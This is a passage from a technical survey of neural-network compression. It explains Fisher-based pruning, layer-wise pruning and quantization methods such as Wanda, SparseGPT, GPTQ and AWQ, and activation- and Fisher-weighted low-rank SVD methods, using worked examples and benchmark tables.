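They use the same idea to delete a whole *feature map*, the grid of values that one filter in an image network produces. They multiply the map by a mask m = 1 and treat m as the parameter to delete. Its saliency is half the mean squared derivative with respect to m. When the map feeds into another layer, this derivative is the sum of θg over the map's outgoing weights, so its square includes the interactions between those weights. If the effects of two outgoing weights cancel, the mask's saliency is correctly 0, but adding the weights' separate saliencies would give a positive total.

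On the digit classifier LeNet-5, a version that also took computation into account reduced it to 10% of the original amount, with an error of 0.79% compared with 0.80% before pruning. This is weak evidence for the score itself because, as Theis and colleagues point out, retraining can repair the mistakes of a poor pruning method, especially in a network this small.

### Small drift and deletion

Elastic weight consolidation uses F alone, while Fisher pruning multiplies F by the squared weight. Both follow from the expression ½Fd², where d is the distance the weight moves. During further training, d is unknown and has no fixed relation to the weight's size, so F is a reasonable measure of how strongly to penalize changes to the weight. Pruning sets the weight to zero, so d is the size of the weight, and d² is the squared weight.

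Continual learning and pruning can rank the same weights in opposite orders. Suppose weight A has F = 100 and a value of 0.01, while weight B has F = 1 and a value of 1. A drift of 0.05 increases the estimated loss by 0.125 for A and 0.00125 for B, but deletion increases it by 0.005 for A and 0.5 for B. A continual-learning method should therefore penalize changes to A 100 times more strongly than changes to B, while a pruning method should delete A first.

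Berman and colleagues tested this difference in September 2026 as part of their work on Fisher distance, the length of a weight's path to zero. If F is constant along the path, the length is √F·|θ|. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers and a small vision transformer on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five random seeds for each of the four combinations. They then set weights to zero across the whole network in steps of 10%, without retraining, because retraining could hide the effects of a bad ranking. They averaged F over the model's predictions instead of using the labels in the data.

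The table gives the mean area under the curve of retained accuracy, for which 1 is ideal.

| Score | Fully connected, MNIST | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Transformer, MNIST | Transformer, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, \|θ\| | 0.907 | 0.633 | 0.764 | 0.678 |
| F alone | 0.743 | 0.634 | 0.565 | 0.484 |
| √F·\|θ\|, F computed once | 0.891 | 0.890 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| √F·\|θ\|, F recomputed at each step | 0.924 | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.791 |
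| F averaged along each weight's path | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.791 |

F alone did worse than magnitude in three of the four settings and tied in the fourth. After half of the transformer's weights were removed, F alone retained 29% of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10, while every version of the Fisher distance retained more than 94%. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, magnitude pruning lost half the accuracy after removing 60% of the weights, while the Fisher-distance methods lost about 3%. MNIST is an easy task that left little room for improvement, and the Fisher distance with F computed only once did slightly worse than magnitude there.

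Using more points along each weight's path barely helped. When Berman and colleagues increased the number from 2 to 17 on the fully connected MNIST network, the computation took 5.8 times as long, but the area varied by only 0.0023, with no trend. They inferred that F changes slowly between a weight's trained value and zero, at least in networks of this size.

These results support the pruning score that Theis and colleagues derived in 2018 more than they support a new method. The square of √F·|θ| is Fθ², which is twice that score. Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so both scores give the same deletion order if they use the same estimate of F. Berman and colleagues cite Theis and colleagues for their "Fisher" baseline, but that baseline is F alone, without the squared weight. It applies a score suited to small drift to deletion, so its failure is not evidence against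 Fisher pruning in its original form.

Berman and colleagues add a geometric derivation and a controlled comparison, but all their scores still treat the Fisher matrix as diagonal. The ranking therefore ignores pairs of weights that could replace each other, as in the Surgeon example. Recomputing F helps only after one weight in such a pair has been deleted, and a step that deletes thousands of weights together may delete both.

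### Trimming experts in a language model

A *mixture-of-experts* model has layers that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Each token uses only a fraction of the model, but all the experts take up memory. *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) removed half of the expert parameters from four such models and compared several ways of choosing which half.

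Earlier work commonly ranks experts by how often the router selects them, by the average weight the router gives them, or by the size of their parameters. He and colleagues instead use the empirical Fisher diagonal, computed from 128 calibration samples. They also try deleting parts of experts rather than whole experts. An expert expands its input into a longer list of intermediate values, then maps that list back to the original width. Deleting one intermediate value, or dimension, removes the weights that produce it and the weights that take it as input, so every expert is kept but becomes smaller. The score for a dimension is the average squared gradient over all those weights.

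The table shows average test scores after compression, with no retraining. The averages cover nine general tests for the two smaller models and six tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning for the two larger ones.

| Model | Original | Whole experts, by selection frequency | Whole experts, by F | Single dimensions, by F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 43.3 | 15.7 | 26.4 | 43.4 |
| OLMoE | 35.9 | 17.1 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
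| Qwen3-30B | 51.3 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 70.8 | 2.0 | 75.2 | 75.8 |

All three rival rankings averaged below 20 on every model. He et al. attribute these failures both to poor importance scores and to deleting whole experts, and the contribution of each varies greatly between models. On OLMoE, ranking whole experts by F instead of selection frequency gained less than one point, and almost all the improvement came from pruning units smaller than a whole expert. On Qwen3-30B, changing the score accounted for about 59 of the 62 points gained.

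The averages make compression look safer than it is. The compressed Qwen1.5-MoE matches the original overall, but its score fell from 59.3 to 49.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 35.9 to 27.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A rise from 76.7 to 92.2 on a simpler arithmetic test offset much of these losses. Both larger models score higher after losing half their expert parameters, which He and colleagues explain partly by the removal of brittle shortcuts and unsuitable output formats. If that is right, the original scores understate what those models could do, and a higher score after compression doesn't mean that every ability survived.

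He and colleagues' score has no factor for weight size, so it resembles the score that performed badly in Berman and colleagues' experiments. One plausible reason it works here is that each dimension pools thousands of weights. Average weight size probably varies much less between dimensions than weight size varies between single weights, so leaving it out changes the ranking less. He and colleagues' main comparison did not include a version with squared weights, which would have shown whether the omission matters.

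He and colleagues also tested the highest-ranked dimensions. In Qwen1.5-MoE, they set to zero the 12 dimensions with the highest F on mathematics problems, out of about 1.35 million. The GSM8K score fell from 35.9 to 0.8 and the HumanEval score from 32.6 to 4.3, while MMLU fell only from 59.3 to 53.4. The damage was therefore not specific to mathematics. Their measurements support the explanation that the change disrupted the large share of attention that language models normally give to the first token of a text, which earlier work suggests stabilizes the generation of long answers. After the change, attention to the first token fell by roughly 70% in the middle layers, and the model often echoed its prompt or produced garbled text. MMLU fell much less because its multiple-choice questions require only a single token.

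These dimensions also have unusually large activations, from 7 to 450 times the median. This follows partly from the formula for F. The gradient of a weight applied to an intermediate value is that value multiplied by a gradient from further downstream, so F already includes the squared activation as a factor. Among the 12, the rankings by F and by average activation have a correlation of 0.91, and He and colleagues caution against treating this as independent confirmation. The rival rankings in their main comparison applied only to whole experts, so activation size, measured for each dimension, might have identified many of the same dimensions without gradients.

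## Activation statistics in pruning and quantization

Computing Fisher information for a language model requires backpropagating through the whole network. Most popular compression methods avoid this by pursuing an easier goal. They take one layer at a time and try to keep its output the same, and the only information about the data this requires is the second moment of the layer's inputs.

### The error in one layer's output

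Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and compression changes W to W + Δ. The output moves by Δx, and the squared length of that movement is xᵀΔᵀΔx. This number is also the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix ΔxxᵀΔᵀ. Averaging over the calibration set affects only the factor xxᵀ, so

E‖Δx‖² = tr(ΔAΔᵀ), where A = E[xxᵀ].

The identity holds for changes of any size because the layer is linear. It contains no gradient because the target is the layer's output, not the model's loss. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) sums over tokens instead of averaging, which only multiplies the error by the number of tokens.

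Each row δ of Δ adds a term δAδᵀ to the trace, and A is the same for every row. Compressing a layer with 4,096 outputs therefore splits into 4,096 separate problems that share the matrix A. Pruning and quantization differ only in the changes they allow. Pruning must set some weights to zero, while quantization must move every weight to one of a few permitted values.

### Wanda: the diagonal alone

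The pruning method of Sun and colleagues, which they named Wanda, gives the weight from input j to output i the score

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖,

where ‖xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squares over all N calibration tokens. Since ‖xⱼ‖² = N·Aⱼⱼ, the squared score is N times the mean squared error from deleting that weight alone. The score uses only the diagonal of A.

For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and 0.5, with corresponding input norms of 0.1 and 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, 0.5. The Wanda scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so Wanda deletes the weight of 2, which gives a total squared error of 0.04 instead of 0.25.

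Wanda starts at the first layer and runs the calibration set through it to get the norms. It ranks the weights within each row of the weight matrix by score, sets the lowest half (or another chosen share) to zero, and leaves the rest unchanged. The next layer then receives activations from the pruned layer, and the procedure repeats.

Sorting within rows can produce a larger layer error than sorting across the whole layer. Suppose a second neuron has weights 0.2 and 0.1 on the same two inputs, giving scores of 0.02 and 0.1. Deleting the two lowest scores in the layer removes both of its weights, and if the inputs are uncorrelated, the total squared error is 0.0104. Deleting one weight per row raises the error to 0.0404. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that sorting within rows gave better language models. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, where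 lower is better. LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.68 before pruning. With half its weights deleted, its perplexity was 7.26 when sorting by row and 7.95 when sorting by layer. They saw no such advantage in image classifiers.

The same experiment complicates the case for using activations. When Sun and colleagues compared only weights that share an input, the factor ‖xⱼ‖ was the same for every weight, so Wanda reduced to magnitude pruning. The perplexity was 8.86, against 17.29 for magnitude pruning that compared weights across a whole layer. Deleting the same number of weights from every input, which requires no data, therefore achieved 84% of Wanda's improvement over the usual magnitude baseline, and the activations account for the rest.

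Mean squares are also easy to estimate. With a single calibration sequence instead of 128, Wanda's perplexity rose only from 7.26 to 7.66.

### SparseGPT: compensating for deleted weights

The diagonal of A gives no information about whether other inputs could stand in for a missing one. Suppose the two weights from the Optimal Brain Surgeon example, both equal to 1, have inputs with mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Deleting the first weight raises the mean squared output error by 1, or by 0.19 if the second weight rises to 1.9 to compensate. Here A replaces the Hessian, and both increases are twice the earlier ones because this error has no factor of ½. The 0.19 is the variance left in x₁ after subtracting 0.9x₂, its best linear prediction from x₂. In general, deleting weight j with full compensation raises the error by wⱼ²/[A⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, where 1/[A⁻¹]ⱼⱼ is the mean squared error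 of the best linear prediction of input j from all the others. Wanda gives both weights the same score whether the correlation is 0.9 or 0. Sun and colleagues show that its squared score is the compensated increase calculated with the off-diagonal entries of A set to zero.

Exact compensation is too slow for a large layer because each row loses a different set of weights and so needs the inverse of a different part of A. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) instead works through the columns of W from left to right, and when it deletes a weight, it adjusts only the weights to the right in the same row. The adjustable columns are then the same for every row, so all rows can share one sequence of inverses, each computed from the previous one by a step of Gaussian elimination. For a layer with thousands of inputs and outputs, this cuts the computation by a factor of thousands.

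SparseGPT chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns. For each weight, it estimates the error that deletion would cause after the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate, using values that already include the adjustments from earlier columns. The denominator of this estimate is the same for every weight in a column, so selecting weights one column at a time would amount to magnitude pruning. SparseGPT pruned the 175-billion-parameter model OPT-175B in under four and a half hours on one GPU, and it could remove 50 to 60% of the weights with little loss of accuracy. Magnitude pruning preserved the model's accuracy only up to 10% and destroyed it beyond 30%.

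When the columns are pruned in a fixed order, few weights remain to compensate for errors near the right edge of the matrix. *ROSE* (2026) reorders the columns so that those with the largest expected errors are pruned first, while the most weights can still be adjusted. This lowered the layer error at every level of pruning, and reversing the order raised it.

Compensation should always lower the layer error, and *ROSE* confirms that SparseGPT's is consistently below Wanda's. The benefit to the whole model is less consistent. On LLaMA-7B with half the weights deleted, SparseGPT reached a perplexity of 7.22 and Wanda 7.26. When Sun and colleagues added compensation to Wanda's selection, perplexity worsened slightly, from 7.26 to 7.32. With 70% deleted, compensation cut it from 84.50 to 29.65, though neither model would be very useful. Compensation seems to matter once pruning has to delete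 weights that the layer needs. It is also slow. Computing the scores for LLaMA-65B took 1,353 seconds with SparseGPT and 5.6 with Wanda.

### GPTQ and AWQ: rounding instead of deleting

A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values. The simplest way to quantize is to round each weight to the nearest permitted value. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) instead rounds one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. It uses the same formulas as SparseGPT, which came a few months later, except that the error is the weight w minus its rounded value instead of w itself.

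Suppose the same two correlated inputs have weights of 0.4 and 0.4, and only whole-number weights are allowed. Rounding to nearest makes both weights 0, so δ = (−0.4, −0.4) and the mean squared output error is 0.608. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0 and adds 0.9 × 0.4 to the second, which becomes 0.76 and rounds to 1. This gives δ = (−0.4, 0.6) and an error of 0.088, about a seventh as large, even though the second weight ends up farther from its original value.

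An earlier algorithm chose, at each step, the weight whose rounding would add the least error. Frantar and colleagues found that any fixed order did nearly as well on large layers, possibly because the earlier algorithm leaves the weights that are hardest to round until the end, when few unrounded weights remain to compensate for the error. If one input is an exact linear combination of others, A has no inverse, so they add 1% of the average diagonal entry to every diagonal entry. They also compute the needed rows of the inverses in advance, using a Cholesky decomposition (a factorization into triangular matrices), because repeated updates accumulate numerical errors that can push the weights in the wrong direction. GPTQ quantized models of 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours.

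Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) make no such adjustments in *AWQ* (activation-aware weight quantization). They first rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of input channels with the largest activations at full precision lowered the perplexity to 11.39. Keeping the 1% with the largest weights gave 22.37, and keeping a random 1% gave 24.23.

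Mixing two precisions in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so Lin and colleagues protect these channels by rescaling them. They multiply the weights of an important input by a factor s before rounding, and divide the input by s when the model runs. Without rounding, this would not change the output. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.05, but doubling the weight first and halving its input reduces the maximum effective error to 0.025. The spacing of the permitted values depends on the largest weight in a group of 128, and doubling a few weights seldom raises that maximum. A factor of 2 on the top 1% of channels lowered the perplexity to 11.92. A factor of 4 gave a worse perplexity of 12.36 because it more often raised the maximum, which widened the spacing and made the rounding coarser for the other weights in the group.

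The final method sets each channel's factor to its average absolute activation raised to a power α between 0 and 1, and searches a range of values for the α that gives the smallest output error. The average absolute value usually ranks channels in much the same way as a second moment, though it is not one itself. The off-diagonal entries of A affect the output error, but they influence the method only through α, which is one number per layer. Lin and colleagues argue that this makes AWQ less likely than GPTQ to overfit the calibration set.

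### How the four methods compare in 2026

All four remain standard baselines. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights from two models without retraining and measured the percentage of the original scores that each model kept, averaged over general, commonsense, coding and mathematical tasks. With the usual web text for calibration, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 40.0% with SparseGPT, 34.0% with Wanda and 9.5% with magnitude pruning. Qwen2.5-7B kept 50.1%, 47.6% and 14.5%, respectively. Both data-based methods did far better than magnitude pruning, but even SparseGPT lost about half of the original scores. A more varied calibration set widened SparseGPT's lead over Wanda.

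Retraining removes most of the difference between Wanda and SparseGPT. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used each method to delete half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained the pruned models on 50 billion more tokens. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 68.1% after Wanda and 67.5% after SparseGPT.

Wanda doesn't always outperform magnitude pruning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) describes Wanda as consistently better, and on Llama 3.2 1B with half the weights removed, perplexity was 53.1 with Wanda and 2,583 with magnitude pruning. But in the same paper, magnitude pruning did better on Gemma 3 1B when 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights were removed. At 30%, perplexity was 333 with magnitude pruning and 822 with Wanda. The magnitude baseline used one threshold for the whole network, while Wanda removed the same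 share of weights from every row, so the result may reflect how the removals were distributed as much as how the weights were scored.

For quantization, *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) compared GPTQ, AWQ and rounding to nearest on two difficult sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. GPTQ lost the least performance, while AWQ lost around 20% on Gemma3-27B-IT, which looks like a problem with that model family. The number of bits often matters more than the method. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that 4-bit models mostly kept their accuracy, with larger losses on reasoning tasks, in small models and at 3 bits. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), 3-bit AWQ cut accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0%. The average chain of reasoning also grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens, which may cancel out the computation saved by quantization.

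### How much later layers care about each output

*OPTIMA* (2025) states the assumption behind all these methods, which is that the final error will be small if each layer's output stays close to the original. But the squared error weights all of a layer's outputs equally, even though some affect later layers more than others.

*EfficientXpert* (2025) gives a two-layer example. The input is (3, 6), the first weight matrix has rows (2, 4) and (2, 1), and the second has rows (4, 8) and (4, 1). In the first matrix, deleting the first weight of the first row lowers the first intermediate value by 6, and deleting the second weight of the second row lowers the second intermediate value by 6, so each deletion causes a squared error of 36 at the first layer. The second layer multiplies the first intermediate value by 4 and 4, and the second by 8 and 1, so the squared error at its output is 1,152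 for the first deletion and 2,340 for the second.

Correcting for this requires gradients. GuidedQuant, a 2025 variant of GPTQ, replaces A for output j with the average of (∂ℓ/∂yⱼ)²xxᵀ, where ℓ is the model's loss on a token, so tokens count for more when their loss is more sensitive to that output. The gradient of ℓ with respect to row j of the weights is (∂ℓ/∂yⱼ)x, so this matrix is the empirical Fisher for that row. To save memory, GuidedQuant averages the matrices over groups of outputs.

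*G2PTQ* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares it with GPTQ and with the paper's own method, which tries to preserve the output of a whole transformer block (an attention layer and the feed-forward layers after it) and recomputes gradients as quantization proceeds. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering tests for LLaMA3-8B, which scores 69.8% before quantization. The table also includes GPTAQ, a variant of GPTQ that corrects for errors from earlier layers.

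| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 66.0 | 41.6 | 29.1 |
| GPTQ | 68.4 | 64.6 | 38.6 |
| GPTAQ | 68.7 | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| GuidedQuant | 68.8 | 66.0 | 43.2 |
| G2PTQ, most frequent updates | 69.4 | 66.6 | 51.2 |

At 4 bits, plain GPTQ is within 1.4 points of the original, so a better objective can gain little. At 2 bits, the objective matters a great deal. However, using gradients alone does not guarantee an improvement. On Qwen3.5-2B, GuidedQuant was within about half a point of GPTQ at both 2 and 3 bits. In a separate test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model at 3 bits, changing the target from the layer's output to the block's output produced 4.3 of the 6.7 points that the full method gained. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method took 2.24 hours, compared with 0.43 hours for GPTQ.

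### Errors from earlier layers

Compressing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so an A computed from the original network no longer matches the compressed network's activations. Wanda therefore recomputes its norms after each layer. This corrects the inputs, but the target output is still the original weights applied to those new inputs, so it includes the error from earlier layers. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 1 and its input was 2, but earlier compression has reduced the input to 1.8. Keeping the weight at 1 gives a layer error of zero, even though the output is 0.2 below the original network's and a weight of 1.11 would have restored it. GPTAQ adds a term to the objective for the error from earlier layers, which accounts for its gains over GPTQ in the table.

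The final effect of an error also depends on where it starts. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B at a time and tracked it through the rest of the network. Noise at 1% of the size of the activations, chosen to match the effect of pruning, grew if it started in an early layer and usually shrank if it started in a middle or late one. Noise at 0.01% grew wherever it started. A linear approximation of the network, which is accurate for tiny errors, would therefore predict growth in many layers where errors of realistic size shrink. Using these measurements to shift deletions towards layers where errors shrink reduced perplexity by an average of 7% at 70% sparsity (the share of weights deleted). This is a modest gain, and models pruned that heavily already perform poorly.

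Layer errors are also a poor guide to how much to prune each layer. Activations grow with depth, so the same relative damage produces a larger squared error in a later layer. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) notes that methods with local scores therefore need each layer's share of the deletions to be set separately from the scores, and that most use the same share for every layer.

Reducing error within a layer doesn't reliably improve the whole model. *QK-Wanda* (2026) modifies Wanda for the part of an attention layer that determines which earlier tokens to draw on. This depends on products of query and key vectors, so the method jointly scores the weights that produce them. Across 15 models and nine levels of pruning, it lowered the error in these products in 133 of 135 comparisons with Wanda, but lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 in only 103. With 80% of these weights deleted, it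 had higher perplexity than Wanda on all four Llama 3 models, even though the error it was designed to reduce was lower on three of them.

In *The Unseen Frontier*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) blame the layer-by-layer objective for the "sparsity wall", the sharp decline in performance that most methods show once they delete more than 50 to 60% of a language model's weights. Their method, ELSA, instead minimizes the loss of the whole model while gradually forcing weights to zero, using the squared gradients that Adam already stores to decide which ones. On OPT-125M, going from 60% to 80% sparsity raised SparseGPT's perplexity from 49.83 to over 1,000, but raised ELSA's only from 42.99 to 47.45. A model can clearly still work at sparsity levels beyond the wall. It is harder to tell how much of the decline comes from the layer-by-layer objective, because ELSA also trains the surviving weights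 on far more signal than a one-pass method receives.

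## Low-rank approximation weighted by activations and gradients

Low-rank approximation replaces an m × n weight matrix W with the product of an m × k matrix and a k × n matrix, which together hold k(m + n) numbers instead of mn, whereas pruning and quantization keep the matrix's shape. The *rank* k is the number of independent directions that can pass through the layer. Ordinary hardware runs the two smaller multiplications quickly, but it gains little speed from zeros scattered through a matrix without special support. *GA-SVD* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 20.8% higher throughput and 38.9% lower memory use for Mistral-7B with 40% of its parameters removed in this way.

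Low-rank factorization removes a larger share of a matrix's directions than of its parameters. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has up to 4,096 directions, but the two factors hold fewer numbers than W only when k is below 2,048. Removing 20% of the parameters leaves k = 1,638, so the layer loses 60% of its directions. The choice of which directions to keep therefore matters a lot.

### Why plain truncation minimizes the wrong error

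The singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with gains σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … Plain truncation keeps the first k pieces, which add up to a matrix W′ of rank k. Its error ‖W − W′‖², the sum of squared differences between entries, equals the sum of the squared gains of the discarded pieces. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k has a smaller error.

But engineers want to preserve the output Wx, not the entries of W. The two goals coincide only when the inputs are equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated, so that A is a multiple of the identity matrix. For any other A, start from the layer's output error, tr(ΔAΔᵀ), with Δ = W − W′. Factor the second moment as A = SSᵀ, for example with a Cholesky decomposition. Then

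E‖Δx‖² = tr(ΔSSᵀΔᵀ) = ‖WS − W′S‖².

This is again a plain distance between matrices, now between WS and W′S. Multiplying by an invertible S does not change a matrix's rank, so the best W′S is the truncated decomposition of WS. Multiplying that by S⁻¹ gives W′. Abbasi and colleagues prove in their paper on Zero Sum SVD that the output error equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values of WS.

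The procedure is a form of *whitening* because S⁻¹x has the identity matrix as its second moment. Every S with SSᵀ = A leads to the same W′. As in GPTQ, implementations add a small constant to the diagonal of A to make it invertible.

Take W = diag(3, 1) and A = diag(0.01, 1), so the larger weight has the weaker input. Truncating W to rank 1 keeps the weight of 3 and discards the weight of 1, which gives an output error of 1² × 1 = 1. With S = diag(0.1, 1), the whitened matrix WS is diag(0.3, 1). Truncating WS discards the 0.3 instead, and the error is 0.3² = 0.09. Multiplying the truncated matrix by S⁻¹ gives W′ = diag(0, 1).

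The best low-rank approximation depends on the correlations between inputs as well as their sizes. Let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and let the two inputs have mean square 1 and correlation 0.9. Both singular values of W are 1, so they give plain truncation no basis for choosing which direction to drop. Dropping the second input gives an error of 1. The singular values of WS are √1.9 and √0.1, so whitened truncation keeps the sum of the two inputs and discards their difference, which gives an error of 0.1. Rescaling each input separately would not favor this choice, because the two inputs have the same size.

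### From input scales to full second moments

Three earlier methods, now used as baselines, differ in the matrix they multiply W by before truncating. Activation-aware SVD (ASVD) scales each column of W by the average size of the matching input. SVD-LLM multiplies W by the full factor S. Fisher-weighted SVD (FWSVD) uses gradients. It sums the diagonal Fisher values along each row of W and multiplies the row by the square root of the sum. Weighting every entry separately would follow the diagonal Fisher more closely, but SVD could not solve the resulting problem.

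Abbasi and colleagues removed 20% of the parameters from several models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Weighting | OPT-6.7B | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | | 10.86 | 6.78 | 4.10 |
| Plain SVD | None | 66,275 | 18,644 | 946 |
| FWSVD | Row sums of the diagonal Fisher | 14,559 | 2,758 | 15.98 |
| ASVD | Average size of each input | 82.00 | 16.23 | 6.74 |
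| SVD-LLM | Full second moment of the inputs | 16.04 | 8.41 | 6.61 |

Plain truncation leaves all three models unusable. Most of the recovery comes from accounting for the size of each input, which FWSVD's row totals do not record separately. The off-diagonal entries of A add little on LLaMA-30B but a great deal on OPT-6.7B, and they help more as compression increases. On LLaMA-7B with 20% of the parameters removed, perplexity was 11.14 for ASVD and 7.94 for SVD-LLM. With 40% removed, it was 1,407 for ASVD and 13.11 for SVD-LLM.

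Even the better of these results is poor compared with pruning. SVD-LLM raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity more by removing a fifth of the parameters than Wanda did by removing half the weights, which gave a perplexity of 7.26. The advantage of low-rank approximation is that it improves speed and memory use on ordinary hardware.

### K-FAC: second moments on both sides

Like Wanda and GPTQ, SVD-LLM weights all of a layer's outputs equally. The diagonal Fisher would distinguish between outputs, but it would discard the correlations that make whitening effective. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, keeps correlations on both the input and output sides of the weight matrix while remaining small enough to be practical.

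For one token, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to W is gxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output. The entry for the weight from input j to output i is gᵢxⱼ. The Fisher entry for that weight and the weight from input l to output k is therefore E[gᵢgₖxⱼxₗ]. K-FAC assumes that products of gradients are independent of products of activations, so the average splits in two:

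E[gᵢgₖxⱼxₗ] ≈ E[gᵢgₖ] E[xⱼxₗ] = GᵢₖAⱼₗ.

If we list the weights row by row, the matrix of these entries is the *Kronecker product* G ⊗ A, which replaces each entry Gᵢₖ of G with the block GᵢₖA, so F ≈ G ⊗ A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, F has about 280 trillion entries, while G and A together have about 34 million.

K-FAC's assumption that activations and gradients are independent can fail badly. Suppose a single weight has an input x that is 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, and a gradient g that is also 1 on half and 0 on the rest. K-FAC always estimates the weight's Fisher information as ½ × ½ = ¼. The correct value is ½ if x and g are nonzero on the same tokens, and 0 if they are never nonzero on the same token.

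With this form of F, the predicted rise in loss from changing W by Δ is ½ tr(GΔAΔᵀ). If we factor G = RRᵀ as well as A = SSᵀ, the trace becomes ‖RᵀΔS‖². The derivation for one-sided whitening then applies, so we decompose RᵀWS, truncate it, and multiply by the inverse of Rᵀ on the left and of S on the right. In the diagonal example, if the loss is much more sensitive to the first output, with G = diag(25, 1), then RᵀWS = diag(1.5, 1) and truncation keeps the first direction instead of the second.

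### GFWSVD: fitting the two factors to the Fisher matrix

Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity*, use this two-sided truncation but obtain the factors differently. Their method, generalized Fisher-weighted SVD (GFWSVD), searches for the Kronecker product closest to the empirical Fisher matrix, measured by squared differences between entries. It does not assume independence. In the one-weight example, it would return the correct value in both cases.

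Van Loan and Pitsianis showed in 1993 how to find the Kronecker product closest to F. They reorder the entries of F so that every Kronecker product becomes the outer product of two vectors. The closest Kronecker product then corresponds to the leading term of the reordered matrix's singular value decomposition, and reshaping that term's two vectors into square matrices gives the factors.

The reordered matrix is far too large to store, but the Lanczos method, which finds leading singular vectors, only has to multiply it by vectors. Each multiplication reduces to products of the form DᵀZD, where D is the gradient of W on one batch and Z is a matrix of the layer's size. For a layer of Llama 2 7B with 45 million weights, F has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, and the fit took 183 seconds on one graphics processor.

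Given the factors, the two-sided truncation gives the best rank-k approximation in closed form. Chekalina and colleagues prove this by assuming that the weights follow a matrix normal distribution, which they concede is unlikely to hold in modern networks. This assumption matters little, because the algebra requires only the Kronecker form of F. They also show that FWSVD is the special case in which one factor is the identity and the other is diagonal.

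The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B Chat, with accuracy averaged over six tests of commonsense and scientific reasoning.

| Method | Perplexity, 20% removed | Accuracy, % | Perplexity, 40% removed | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 6.94 | 59 | 6.94 | 59 |
| FWSVD | 66.18 | 42 | 9,286 | 31 |
| ASVD | 18.33 | 45 | 2,992 | 31 |
| SVD-LLM | 12.10 | 48 | 25.16 | 38 |
| GFWSVD | 11.1 | 50 | 16.70 | 41 |

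GFWSVD was the best of the four at both levels. With half the parameters removed, its perplexity was lower than SVD-LLM's (37.80 against 56.72), but both averaged 33% accuracy on these tests, about the same as guessing.

Some of GFWSVD's lead over SVD-LLM may not come from its use of gradients. Chekalina and colleagues gave GFWSVD a different rank in each layer, based on importance scores, but ran SVD-LLM with its default settings, which compress every layer equally. They left SVD-LLM out of the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, where GFWSVD kept 53% accuracy after a 20% reduction and ASVD kept only 35%. Their Fisher estimate is also crude, because it comes from 75 gradients, each averaged over a batch of 128 text samples. Gradients of opposite sign within a batch cancel, as in the batched estimator that van de Ven criticized.

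A separate test shows more directly that correlations help. At a 10% reduction of Llama 2 7B Chat, GFWSVD reached a perplexity of 8.77. Its perplexity was 10.94 with only the diagonals of its two factors, not far from FWSVD's 11.53, and 8.85 with only the off-diagonal entries.

Chekalina and colleagues acknowledge that approximating F with one Kronecker product may miss a noticeable part of the curvature. If F were exactly one Kronecker product, the reordered matrix would have a single nonzero singular value, but in some layers of Llama 2 the singular values decline slowly. A sum of several Kronecker products would fit better, but the two-sided truncation would then no longer solve the problem in closed form.

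### A closer fit to the Fisher matrix can compress worse

*Mind the Approximation* (Thoma, Groezinger et al., 2026) tests whether a better approximation of F leads to a better compressed model. The experiments use vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process each patch as a token. Each layer applies the same weights to all tokens, so the gradient for one image is the sum Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ. The outer product of this gradient with itself, and therefore F, contains a term for every pair of tokens.

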